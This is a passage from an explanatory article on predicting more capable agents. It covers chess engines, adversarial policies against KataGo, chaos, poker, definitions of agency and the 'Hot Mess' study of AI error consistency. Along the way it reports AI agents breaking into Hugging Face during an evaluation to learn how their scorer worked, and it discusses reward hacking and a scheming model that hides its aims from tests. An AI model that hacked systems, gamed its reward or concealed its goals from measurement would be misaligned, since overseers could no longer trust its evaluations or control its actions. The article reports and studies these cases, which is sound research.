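| Another club player | 30% | 5% | 24% |
| Random imitator | 5.45% | 5.45% | 5% |

The imitator plays the sacrifice 5.45% of the time whether or not it is brilliant, so she learns nothing about the move's quality from seeing the imitator play it. She still thinks it is 95% likely to be a blunder.

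Arbital reaches the same conclusion from how Deep Blue chooses its moves. Deep Blue plays the sacrifice because it has scored that move above every other, including the rook move the club player expected. The rook move may be worse than she thought, but the sacrifice also had to beat all the other moves, so it is most likely much better than it looks. She should therefore change her opinion of both the sacrifice and the moves Deep Blue rejected.

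The 83% depends heavily on her belief that Deep Blue almost never blunders in this kind of position. If she thought it would play a losing sacrifice 10% of the time instead of 1%, the chance that the move was brilliant would be only about 32%.

### When the agent's goal is unknown

To be confident about the outcome, a predictor who believes the agent is clever must also know what the agent wants and know the domain well enough to tell which outcomes are possible. The agent must also be competent in the situation it is in.

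If the friend driving to the airport secretly wanted his passenger to miss the flight, the passenger would be wrong to expect to arrive on time, and the friend's knowledge of the city would make the delay more certain. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had to work out their aim afterwards. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

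An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can sometimes infer it. Arbital suggests that if one short description fits the results of everything the agent has done so far, that description may be its goal, and the observer can expect more results of the same kind. This will mislead her if the agent's behaviour so far fits several goals that will later lead to different actions.

She can also make some predictions without knowing the goal. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine and recognise rigid metal pipes and superconducting cables, which carry electricity efficiently. They could conclude that a very capable designer built the machine for some purpose, even if they had no idea what the purpose was. The example relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means, such as energy. She may therefore be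 surer of an agent's methods than of its goal. But this knowledge is of limited use, because she still won't know what a machine will do with the energy it gathers.

### When competence does not cover the situation

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and played far better than any human. The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and while choosing its moves it could consult KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's likely replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

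The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, and KataGo then fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so no single scale of Go skill can describe all four.

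Anyone who relied on KataGo's record would have predicted the wrong winner in almost all of these games. The rule about surprising moves would have misled them further, because when KataGo ignored the threat to its ring of stones, they would have concluded that it had seen something they had missed.

These games are unusual because the adversary had trained specifically to find KataGo's weaknesses. KataGo's record is still a good guide to its games against players who don't know the trick, but a record is a much weaker guide when an opponent is looking for situations that it doesn't cover.

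The weakness has also been hard to remove. KataGo's developer added positions with such rings to its training, and the program then defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against the improved versions. One adversary won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 version, searching about 65,000 positions per move. Another used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91% of its games against a slightly older version, though it won less often when KataGo searched more.

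Tseng and colleagues then tried two defences of their own. In one, they spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but a new adversary with less than 5% of its training compute beat it in 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. In the other, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat it too. People can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the trick, yet as of 2024, programs that could beat any professional had not reliably learned to avoid it.

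### When the domain is unknown

A forecast can fail even when the agent's goal is known and its competence is beyond doubt, because the domain may not allow the expected outcome. A perfect tic-tac-toe player wants to win and never makes a mistake, but she can only draw against a careful opponent, so someone who predicted a win would have misjudged the game.

People understand some parts of the world much better than others. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example of chemistry, which is understood well enough to rule out turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents, however clever the chemist. Much of human psychology is unknown, and people have often been surprised by the tricks that work on it, so it would be much harder to say what a clever agent could never talk somebody into doing.

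### Bostrom's and Nielsen's replies to Vinge

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson reports that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of a singularity and 13 did. Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on a mailing list in September 1998. Two of the commenters, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, disputed the claim that nobody can predict anything about a world with superhuman minds. Yampolskiy later quoted both at length.

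Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he expected economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. Most ambitiously, he suggested that people could influence the first superintelligence's values, because they would build it or become it, and that its technology would then let it reshape the world to suit those values. Each plausible set of values therefore defines an end state, which he called an attractor, and he expected the world to settle into one of them.

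This is the chess forecast on a much larger scale, and it depends even more on knowing the goal. Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could leave the superintelligence with values nobody intended, and that even people who knew its values might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would best satisfy them. His prediction of expansion into space needs less information. If matter and energy are useful for almost any purpose, as Arbital's example of the alien machine suggests, a forecaster could expect the expansion without knowing its purpose.

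Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and called it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about an AI-dominated world. He thought forecasters could at least rule some things out. Relativity, for example, gives strong reason to think that no agent will send a signal faster than light. A prediction like this doesn't depend on knowing the agent's goal or skill, but it rules out very little, and it is only as reliable as the physics behind it.

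In the open discussion, Finney (1998) added that people might be like ants compared with the minds of the future, but that even ants can predict some of what humans do. This is a large concession, because ants do not predict the human projects that matter most to them, such as a plan to build a road over their nest.

In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Bostrom and Nielsen could have accepted both, because something can be harder to understand than anything before it and still be partly predictable. Vinge did not keep to this milder version in his later interviews.

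### Deutsch and the growth of knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, argues that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. To know what scientists will discover next century, a forecaster would have to make the discoveries now. Those discoveries will affect what people do, so the long-term future of any society that keeps learning is unpredictable too.

This argument resembles the copying argument, with discoveries in place of moves, and critics have given the same reply, that a beginner can know Kasparov will beat her at chess without knowing how. Deutsch's defenders answer that a chess program is a bad comparison, because it creates no new knowledge in his sense and only carries out a long calculation within fixed rules. They also accept that small amounts of new knowledge in a narrow area can be predictable. For example, a novelist who hasn't yet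 worked out the whole plot of a book can be fairly sure that she will finish it.

The chess reply works against the claim that new ideas make every outcome unpredictable. Kasparov invents new ideas at the board, and we can still expect him to win. Readers can also expect a favourite author's next novel to be good, though none of them could write it. In both cases, the forecaster can describe the outcome beforehand. Deutsch's argument is strongest when a discovery makes possible something that nobody can yet describe. Someone in 1890 could have bet that physicists would learn more about matter, but she could not have bet on nuclear power stations, because she had no idea what one was. Knowing the physicists' goals and abilities would not have helped, because she lacked knowledge of the domain.

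### Pinball machines and thermostats

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that simple mechanisms can also reach predictable outcomes by unpredictable paths, and one asked whether gravity was therefore a genius. For example, a pinball's path is chaotic, so nobody can predict how it will bounce off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom.

Another reader's answer, in effect, applies the random imitator to the ball. Suppose an observer knows the chance that the ball will go left or right at each bumper. An imaginary ball that followed those chances would also end up in the hole, so the observer can predict the result from them. But an imitator that followed the observer's probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves would often lose, so to predict that Kasparov will win, the observer also has to know that he is trying to win and is good at it.

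The ball also isn't trying to reach the hole. If someone blocks its path, it stops somewhere else, whereas a driver who finds a road closed will take another. One reader made the same point about water, which never climbs a small rise to reach a longer drop on the other side.

The thermostat is a harder case, because it does have something like a goal. A resident who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader who raised the example saw nothing strange in it, or in Kasparov's wins or the drive to the airport. In each case, he argued, a system chooses its actions to produce a result, so the result stays the same while the actions change with circumstances. He added that astronomers don't predict the planets step by step either, since they calculate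 each orbit from a formula and then add corrections.

The thermostat fails the same test as the pinball if the resident can see the room temperature. She could then predict every switch, and an imitator that turned the heating on and off using her probabilities would run it perfectly. If she can't see the temperature, an imitator using her probabilities for each hour would fail to keep the room at 20°C, but only because she lacks that information. The chess imitator, by contrast, uses the probabilities of a club player who sees the same board as Deep Blue and is still unsure what it will do.

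The thermostat has the outward pattern of Vingean uncertainty without the skill gap. But the objection does count against the airport example. A passenger with a map and a traffic report could predict most of the turns, and the driver knows the city better without being any smarter. The drive is a good example of predicting a result from a goal, but chess better illustrates facing a more capable agent. Yudkowsky would probably accept part of this. He wrote that "intelligence" was too narrow a word and preferred "optimization process", which also covers natural selection, where nobody can predict the exact form of the next organism.

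### Demski's definition of an agent

In 2022 Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, used the same pattern to describe a form of agency that he called Vingean. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more. He can't predict her actions, but he expects them to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. If he knows that she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he concludes that there is probably cheese to the left. He doesn't need to track her beliefs separately from his own, because he never expects her to be wrong where he is right. If Bob later becomes smarter than Alice and can work out each of her moves, she is no longer a Vingean agent to him, even though she hasn't changed.

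Demski's *Meaning and Agency* (2023) turned this into a formal definition. It starts from a problem with an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky, which measures how strongly something steers towards a goal by comparing its results with a baseline. For the airport drive, the baseline might be a car that turns at random at every junction. Demski objects that this baseline is artificial, because the passenger actually believes his friend will get him to the airport. To construct the baseline, the passenger has to forget that his friend is trying to reach the airport while remembering everything else. Demski doubts that there is a general way to do this without already identifying the agents.

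He proposes a test called endorsement, which uses the observer's actual beliefs. In the simplest case, Alice endorses Bob's belief about X if learning it would make her adopt it:

P_Alice(X | "P_Bob(X) = p") = p

If Bob has looked at a tossed coin and Alice has not, she endorses his belief about how it landed. She endorses his choice of an action as a pursuit of his goal if, supposing she had that goal, learning of his choice would lead her to choose the same action. Demski proposes that seeing something as an agent means endorsing its choices in this way.

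When Deep Blue sacrifices its queen, the club player thinks the move is 83% likely to be brilliant, and if she were trying to win from that position she would now play it herself. When the random imitator makes the same sacrifice, she still thinks it is probably a blunder and would choose something else. She responds differently even though she had assigned the same probabilities to both players' moves.

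Endorsement alone doesn't measure how capable an agent is, so Demski suggested a way to rank agents. Suppose Alice endorses both Bob and Carol. If she would still follow Carol after learning what Bob chose, but would not still follow Bob after learning what Carol chose, she trusts Carol more. Demski expected that if Carol ranked above Bob and Bob above Dan, Carol would rank above Dan, but a reader found a counterexample. Alice wants to guess how a hidden coin landed. Bob looks at it and reports it wrongly one time in four, and Carol does so one time in a hundred. Dan gives no information about the coin on his own, but he raises his hand whenever Carol is wrong. Alice trusts Carol over Bob and Bob over Dan, but she will go against Carol whenever Dan raises his hand, so Carol does not rank above Dan. Demski accepted the example and wondered whether another way of ranking would avoid the problem.

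Other readers thought the definition left out too much. A strong chess player would not endorse a beginner's moves, so she would not count the beginner as an agent at chess. One reader said that adults do nearly everything better than children, yet children are plainly agents. Demski replied that children qualify because they surprise him often enough in pursuing their own goals. For harder cases, he suggested judging from the viewpoint of an observer with less time or computing power. That would probably include children, but almost anything could then count as an agent to a sufficiently limited observer. The same reader said he could predict that a mountain would wear down without knowing the chemistry or thinking that the mountain had beliefs. He concluded that Demski had defined one important kind of goal-seeking process, but that the general notion was wider.

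*Relative Abstracted Agency*, a post by Audere, also makes agency depend on the observer, but as a matter of degree. At one extreme, an observer predicts something almost entirely from its goals, as an amateur does when she predicts that the chess program Stockfish will win. At the other, she simulates it in full detail. In between, she might ask what she would do in its place, or study its particular habits, as Kasparov did when he gave up material to steer Deep Blue into the kind of position he thought it played badly. She might also treat it as a machine with no goals, as biologists do with single-celled organisms.

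Audere suggests measuring agency as the value to an observer of learning one yes-or-no fact about a thing's goals, divided by the value of learning one about its physical state. This ratio is below one for a rock, because the rock's position is more useful to know than anything about what it might want. It should be above one for a superintelligence, because a person could do little with a single fact about the state of its hardware.

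## How it differs from randomness, chaos and opacity

A club chess player can't predict Deep Blue's next move. She also can't predict a roll of the dice or the path of a pinball, and she may not know what a vending machine with a locked cover will do when she presses an unlabelled button. Only her difficulty with Deep Blue comes from a skill gap. The simplest way to tell these cases apart is to ask what she would need in order to predict correctly.

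| Source | Example | What would remove it | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | A player who rolls dice to choose each move | Seeing the random bits, here the results of the rolls | Repeat the situation exactly, with fresh rolls. The system acts differently. |
| Chaos | A pinball bouncing between disks | Finer measurement of the starting state | Repeat it with a tiny change at the start. The two paths move further apart at every step. |
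| Opacity | A vending machine with a locked cover | A readable mechanism | Show the predictor how it works, without making her any cleverer. She now predicts correctly. |
| Skill gap | Deep Blue | More skill and computation | Ask a stronger player who has never seen the program. She predicts better. |

A grandmaster will predict more of Deep Blue's moves than a club player will, but is no better at guessing how dice will land or what unlabelled buttons do.

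Many real systems are unpredictable for several of these reasons at once. A language model, a program that writes text one fragment at a time, usually uses random numbers to pick each fragment. Nobody fully understands its mechanism, and it may also be better than the observer at the task. An observer who fails to predict it can't tell from that failure alone which of these is the cause.

### A random opponent

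In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky wrote that the unpredictability of intelligence is nothing like noise, because it comes with a predictable result. A reader replied that the same is true of a purely random opponent. A club chess player facing someone who picks legal moves at random can't predict the next move, but she is confident that she will win. Surprising moves even make her more confident, because most of the moves she never considered are bad.

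Unpredictable moves and a predictable result don't prove skill. A club player predictably beats an opponent who moves at random, but she wins because of her own play. If another random player replaced her, neither side would be a clear favourite. Deep Blue stays the favourite when a much stronger player replaces her, so an observer can look for skill by trying stronger opponents and checking whether the result holds.

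Years of study would help the club player predict more of Deep Blue's moves, but not more of a random player's.

### When randomising is part of the skill

Some skilled players randomise on purpose. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, a rule that gives each action a probability and leaves the choice to chance. In poker, it can be the best way to play.

Suppose Ann and Ben have reached the last round of betting, with 100 chips in the pot. Ann holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and Ben knows the two are equally likely. Ann can bet 100 chips or, if her hand is worthless, give it up. If she bets, Ben can call by matching her bet, or fold and let her take the pot.

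| Ann's strategy | Ben's best reply | Ann's average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Bet only unbeatable hands | Fold | 50 |
| Bet every hand | Call | 50 |
| Bet every unbeatable hand and half the worthless ones | Calling and folding are equally good | 75 |

In the mixed strategy, one bet in three is a bluff. When Ben calls, he risks 100 chips to win 200, so he breaks even on average. Ann can announce her strategy in advance and still win 75 chips on average, as long as Ben can't see how she chooses which worthless hands to bet. If she decides by tossing a coin and he sees the result, he will call when it lands on the side she uses for bluffing and fold when it doesn't, and her average drops to 50.

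Ann's skill is in choosing the probabilities. If she could bet only 50 chips, one in four of her bets should be a bluff. Real poker has an enormous number of situations, each with its own best probabilities. Superhuman poker programs work out good probabilities for these situations, then use them to pick actions at random.

A weaker player who faces such a program is therefore uncertain about both the right probabilities and the result of the draw. Study can help her with the probabilities, but even the program's makers can't know its next move before the draw. The copying argument still applies if she has to predict probabilities instead of moves, because anyone who knew them all could make their own draws and play as well as the program.

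Randomising can also cancel a difference in skill. In rock-paper-scissors, a child who rolls a die to choose among the three gestures will break even, on average, against the best player in the world. Engineers also add randomness for other reasons. *Why Be Random?*, an essay on whether randomised behaviour is ever rational, gives the example of AlphaZero, a champion Go program that randomises which moves it explores before choosing one.

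### Chaotic pinball

A pinball's path can become unpredictable without any randomness. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how quickly a small error in aiming makes the path unpredictable. He simplified the game to three disks in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are 5 cm wide. The ball moves in a straight line at a constant speed and bounces off a disk as light bounces off a mirror.

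1. Imagine two balls travelling side by side towards the same disk, a tiny distance d apart.
2. Because the disk is curved, they hit it where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in angle is at least d divided by the radius.
3. A bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2d divided by the radius.
4. They then travel at least 5 cm to the next disk. By that point they are at least 2 × 5 / 2 × d apart, or 5d.

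The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, after 12 bounces it is at least 5¹² times as large, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk in the middle while the other missed it.

Better measurement helps little. A player who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict the ball's path for only about four bounces, and aiming a million times more precisely would add only eight more. She can't improve much beyond that because, under quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position more finely makes its speed less certain, so at that scale the unpredictability of chaos becomes randomness.

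Heninger concludes that the limit applies to any intelligence. A superintelligence with better cameras and a better-made table might beat people at predicting the eighth bounce, but it would fail at about the twelfth. His calculation ignores friction, the slope of the table and the bumpers that kick the ball, which would all make a real game harder to predict.

Chaos differs from a skill gap because it limits the agent as much as the predictor. Deep Blue can calculate what will happen after its own surprising move, but no pinball player can calculate where a ball will go after bouncing off a dozen disks. Professional players therefore avoid the disks. Heninger describes how they catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that scores points and brings the ball back. An expert's game is easier to predict than a beginner's because the expert keeps the ball where she can control it. A forecaster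 might expect other capable agents to avoid chaos too, when they can.

### Opaque systems

A system is opaque to someone who can't understand how it works. Its owner may keep the mechanism secret, or it may be public but too large for anyone to follow. A neural network, for example, consists of millions or billions of numbers, and someone could read them all without learning why the network gives a particular answer.

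Opaque systems can be skilled or unskilled. A neural network's numbers are random before training. The untrained network is as hard to read as the trained one, but it would play chess about as well as someone choosing moves at random. A system with a readable mechanism can also be unpredictable. People had the full instructions for Langton's ant and Deep Blue and still couldn't foresee their moves. People also predict opaque systems all the time. For example, drivers can predict how a car will respond without knowing how its gearbox works.

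Opacity matters when predicting a more capable agent because it can hide the agent's goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal themselves, so they were sure of it. Nobody writes the goals of a trained neural network in the same way, so the outcome of its actions can be as hard to predict as the actions themselves.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, met two kinds of opacity while studying language models' errors. Giving most models a larger budget for reasoning made their errors slightly more consistent, but the researchers could only guess why, because the companies don't publish how these budgets work. They then turned to Qwen3, whose written reasoning anyone can inspect, and counted how often the word "Wait" appeared, as a possible sign that a model was correcting itself. This didn't give them an explanation either. The count had no clear relation to consistency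 on one set of questions, and on another, errors were less consistent where the word was more common.

### Weak agents that search in strange places

An agent can also surprise people while being less capable than they are. Yudkowsky (2015) describes such an AI in *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page about agents whose possible strategies a person can't all hold in mind. The AI searches a part of a large domain that people find hard to handle. He thinks most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things can be seen this way.

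Suppose engineers want a simulated robot to learn to walk, and they reward it for how far its head travels in ten seconds. A program tries a million combinations of bodies and movements, and the winner is a very tall robot that falls over. The result surprises the engineers, but the program didn't need to be smarter than they are to find it. It tried anything the rules allowed, including designs the engineers hadn't considered because they didn't look like walking.

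People also tend to retell the successes. If only one strange design in a million scores well, a program that tries a million has a 63% chance of finding at least one. The designs that fell apart or never moved don't make good stories, so the anecdotes make such programs look far more inventive than they are.

Seeing the winner once is usually enough to remove the surprise. Engineers can see why the tall robot scored well and limit the height of the next one. People could also learn the trick used by the adversary that beat KataGo. By contrast, a club player who has watched one of Deep Blue's games is hardly better at predicting the next.

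Whether such a program counts as weak depends on how broadly one defines the domain. The robot program scored higher under the rules as written than its engineers would have. Although the anecdotes are poor evidence that AI is generally smarter than people, they are good evidence that people overlook options, which a strong agent could also exploit.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Vingean uncertainty requires that an agent's actions together serve its goal, however surprising each one is. Hägele and colleagues asked whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by doing something different each time.

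They ran each model at least 30 times on every question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Dividing the variance by the total error gives a measure called error-incoherence, which runs from 0, where every error is the same, to 1, where the errors cancel out on average.

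The formula is easiest to follow for the programming tasks, where automatic tests checked the model's code. If the code fails a particular test with probability p, the error on that test is p, the bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is 1 − p. A model that fails the test every time scores 0, one that fails nine times in ten scores 0.1 and one that fails once in ten scores 0.9. A model can therefore become more "incoherent" on a test just by failing it less often. The measure gives the share of the error that comes from variance, not the size of the error.

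Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were among the leading reasoning models in summer 2025, along with Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, 5,700 general-knowledge questions and 500 programming problems, with a limit of an hour and 250 messages per problem. The researchers also asked the models about topics such as being disconnected. On one of these questions, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt, though the researchers had picked it as one of the most variable examples.

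The clearest finding was that errors on all the tasks became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were much less consistent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions the errors tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

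Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging removes inconsistent errors but not consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In this respect inconsistent errors behave like randomness. However, averaging requires collecting many answers before acting, so it cannot correct an AI's mistake after the AI has deleted a file or sent a message.

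### What would follow if failures are mostly inconsistent

If most failures are inconsistent, a forecaster can still expect a capable system to succeed at most of its tasks, but she can't expect its failures to serve some other goal. Hägele and colleagues compare such failures to industrial accidents. In a summary of the work, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

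Whether a model's errors are random or consistent would affect which precautions work. Suppose a model errs at random on one task in ten, and a second copy checks its work independently. Both would err on the same task only about one time in a hundred. If the errors are consistent, the copy would make the same mistakes and the check would not catch them. But consistent errors are easier to discover in advance, because a single test run can reveal them.

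Hägele and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about goals that people train into a system by mistake. One example is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in ways its designers didn't intend. Their experiments provide little evidence about this, because nearly all of the tasks had a clear right answer.

### Replies to the study

RobertM's LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) argued that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error would come from variance, but he saw no reason to think this would stop it from coherently pursuing goals against his interests. He added that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He also thought that most of the experiments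 showed consistency staying the same or improving with model size. In his view, the small networks' bias reflected a lack of ability, which is weak evidence of what a powerful system would try to do.

A co-author of the study replied in the comments that "coherence" was a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The co-author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. *From drift to hot mess failures*, a later LessWrong post, uses the narrower label for flakiness in long tasks and makes no claim about deception.

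Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, apologised for sloppy passages in the summary but defended the study. He said that in two of its three main comparisons, more intelligent systems made less consistent errors. One of those two used small networks, and the other was a survey in which 11 people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence or coherence. The third used real language models and had mixed results, so there is little evidence that larger models fail less consistently.

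Sohl-Dickstein said that having the model with tiny bias would be a much better position to be in, because any bad behaviour would be less likely to persist across time and copies. A schemer, meaning an AI that secretly works towards its own goal, would fail in the same direction every time and so show up as bias. RobertM had already told another reader that a schemer might look friendly and inconsistent while people were measuring it. The measure could miss such a system because it counts only the errors that appear in tests, and a system that hides its aims would try not to make any there.

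A reader of RobertM's post raised the problem of mixed strategies. An ideal poker player acts differently in identical situations, so a measure based on a single right action would count her best play as inconsistent error. The problem doesn't undermine the results on science questions, which have one right answer, but it would matter if somebody applied the measure to bargaining, war games or creative writing.

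The main finding wasn't guaranteed, because error-incoherence would fall to zero if models failed the harder tests every time. Another reader thought the finding was obvious, since harder tasks cause more mistakes and nobody should expect systematic misbehaviour to increase with difficulty.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between long and short attempts at the same question. A short chain of reasoning may be able to make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long chain could justify several. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering it. This explanation fits the data as well as the one Hägele and colleagues prefer. The correlation between length and variation can still help identify when today's models are erratic, but predicting how future models will fail requires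 knowing which explanation is right.

The study also can't show how often failures in real use are inconsistent. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, mostly seemed to share an interest in how they were scored. This consistent failure resembles the reward hacking Hägele and colleagues had warned about.

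## How unpredictability changes with the skill gap and the domain

A person who knows perfect play at tic-tac-toe cannot lose, even to an opponent who is superhuman at everything else, but she may not be able to predict his first move. All nine opening squares lead to a draw with perfect play, so a perfect player might choose any of them. If he picks at random, she will guess correctly one time in nine. Her uncertainty doesn't come from a skill gap, because she knows as well as he does that all nine moves are safe.

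Nobody can work out perfect play in chess, so a stronger player can find good moves that a weaker one would not have considered. In the real world, the predictor may not even be able to list the possible actions. Chess is well suited to measuring how much the skill gap matters, because the legal moves are known and millions of games are on record.

### Match rates and bits

The simplest measure is the match rate, meaning how often the predictor's best guess is the move the agent makes. It ignores the rest of her forecast. Her uncertainty in bits takes all of it into account. If she gave the agent's actual move a probability p, her surprise is log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for a coin landing heads and 3 bits for a one-in-eight event. Her uncertainty is the surprise she expects on average:

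uncertainty = sum over all moves of p × log₂(1/p)

Suppose a position has 30 legal moves. If an observer has no idea which one the agent will choose, she gives each a probability of 1/30, and her uncertainty is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. If she gives one move 50% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 29, her uncertainty is 0.5 × log₂ 2 + 0.5 × log₂ 58, or about 3.4 bits.

| Forecast for 30 legal moves | Match rate | Uncertainty in bits |
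|---|---|---|
| The same chance for every move | 3% | 4.9 |
| 50% for one move, the rest spread evenly | 50% | 3.4 |
| 50% for each of two moves | 50% | 1.0 |
| 90% for one move, the rest spread evenly | 90% | 1.0 |

A predictor who has narrowed the agent's move to two equally likely options guesses it correctly half the time. A predictor whose favourite move is right half the time, but who has no idea what else the agent might do, has the same match rate despite knowing much less.

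These figures assume that her forecasts are calibrated. If she gives her favourite move 99% and the agent plays it only half the time, her average surprise is about 5.8 bits, which is more than if she had treated all 30 moves as equally likely.

Some researchers report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprise in bits. A perplexity of 11 means that the predictor is as unsure as if 11 moves were equally likely. *Maia-2* (Tang et al., 2024) reports perplexity for a model that predicts human chess moves, because small gains in match rate can hide larger improvements in the forecast as a whole.

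### An engine against its shallower self

A chess program usually searches one ply ahead (a ply is one move by one player), then two, then three, and has a preferred move after each stage. A version that stops after 13 plies is a weaker player than one that continues to 14. The weaker version would therefore mispredict the stronger one as often as the preferred move changes between those two depths.

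In 1997, Hyatt and Newborn had Hyatt's program Crafty search deeper than usual and counted these changes. Heinz (1999) repeated the experiment in *DarkThought Goes Deep* with his own program, DarkThought, which searched 343 positions from real games to 14 plies each. He published both programs' counts separately for opening, middlegame and remaining positions. The combined counts give these rates.

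| Search reaches | DarkThought changes its favourite | Crafty changes its favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 2 plies | 35% | 39% |
| 5 plies | 29% | 30% |
| 8 plies | 25% | 22% |
| 11 plies | 17% | 17% |
| 14 plies | 14% | 15% |

So DarkThought at 13 plies would have predicted DarkThought at 14 plies correctly in about 86% of positions.

Many of the changes probably mattered little. In *Experimental Results*, Heinz explains that when a program returns to a move it ranked first two or three plies earlier, it is usually choosing among several good moves with nearly equal scores. He therefore also counted "fresh" favourites, which the program had not ranked first at any earlier depth. Between 30% and 50% of the changes were fresh. At 14 plies, DarkThought changed its favourite in 47 positions. The new move was fresh in 16 of these, which is about 5% of all positions.

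Heinz found no conclusive sign that the changes would become rarer beyond 14 plies. Steenhuisen (2005) later ran Crafty to 20 plies, and to 18 plies on a set of 4,500 opening positions. He found that the chance of a new best move falls by a roughly constant proportion with each extra ply, and falls faster in positions near the end of the game. Even so, the changes can add up. If the chance is 16% at 14 plies and each further ply cuts it by a tenth, it will be below 6% ten plies later, but a program that keeps searching indefinitely will still change its choice 1.4 times on average after the 14th ply.

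Engines have improved enormously since then, but their scores still change as they search deeper. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) covers a chess variant that shuffles the back-row pieces to give 960 starting positions. None of the three positions that the engine Stockfish 17.1 scored highest at depth 10 stayed in the top three at depth 20 or beyond, and the top group was still changing between depths 30 and 40. Statistics for all the positions together were much more stable. These results are about scores rather than move choices, so they only suggest that a shallow search would also mispredict a modern engine's moves.

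One extra ply is a small skill gap, and the two versions of DarkThought share all their chess knowledge. A human club player doesn't share it, so she would probably predict DarkThought's moves much less well than its own shallower search does. These figures are best read as the effect of more computation alone.

### Predicting human players

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how well chess programs predict human moves. They took games from Lichess, a chess website where players' ratings rise when they win, and made nine test sets of 10,000 games each for players rated between 1100 and 1900. They left out the first ten plies of each game, which many players know by heart, and any move by a player with under 30 seconds left.

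Stockfish, the strongest engine of the time, matched the human players' moves only 33% to 41% of the time, depending on search depth. Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained networks similar to Leela's on 12 million human games per rating band. These models, called Maia, matched between 46% and 53%.

Stockfish plays far better than any of these people, yet it predicted most of their moves incorrectly. By the copying argument, predicting every move requires at least equal skill, but even much greater skill is not enough. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia search ahead for good moves, its rate of matching human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

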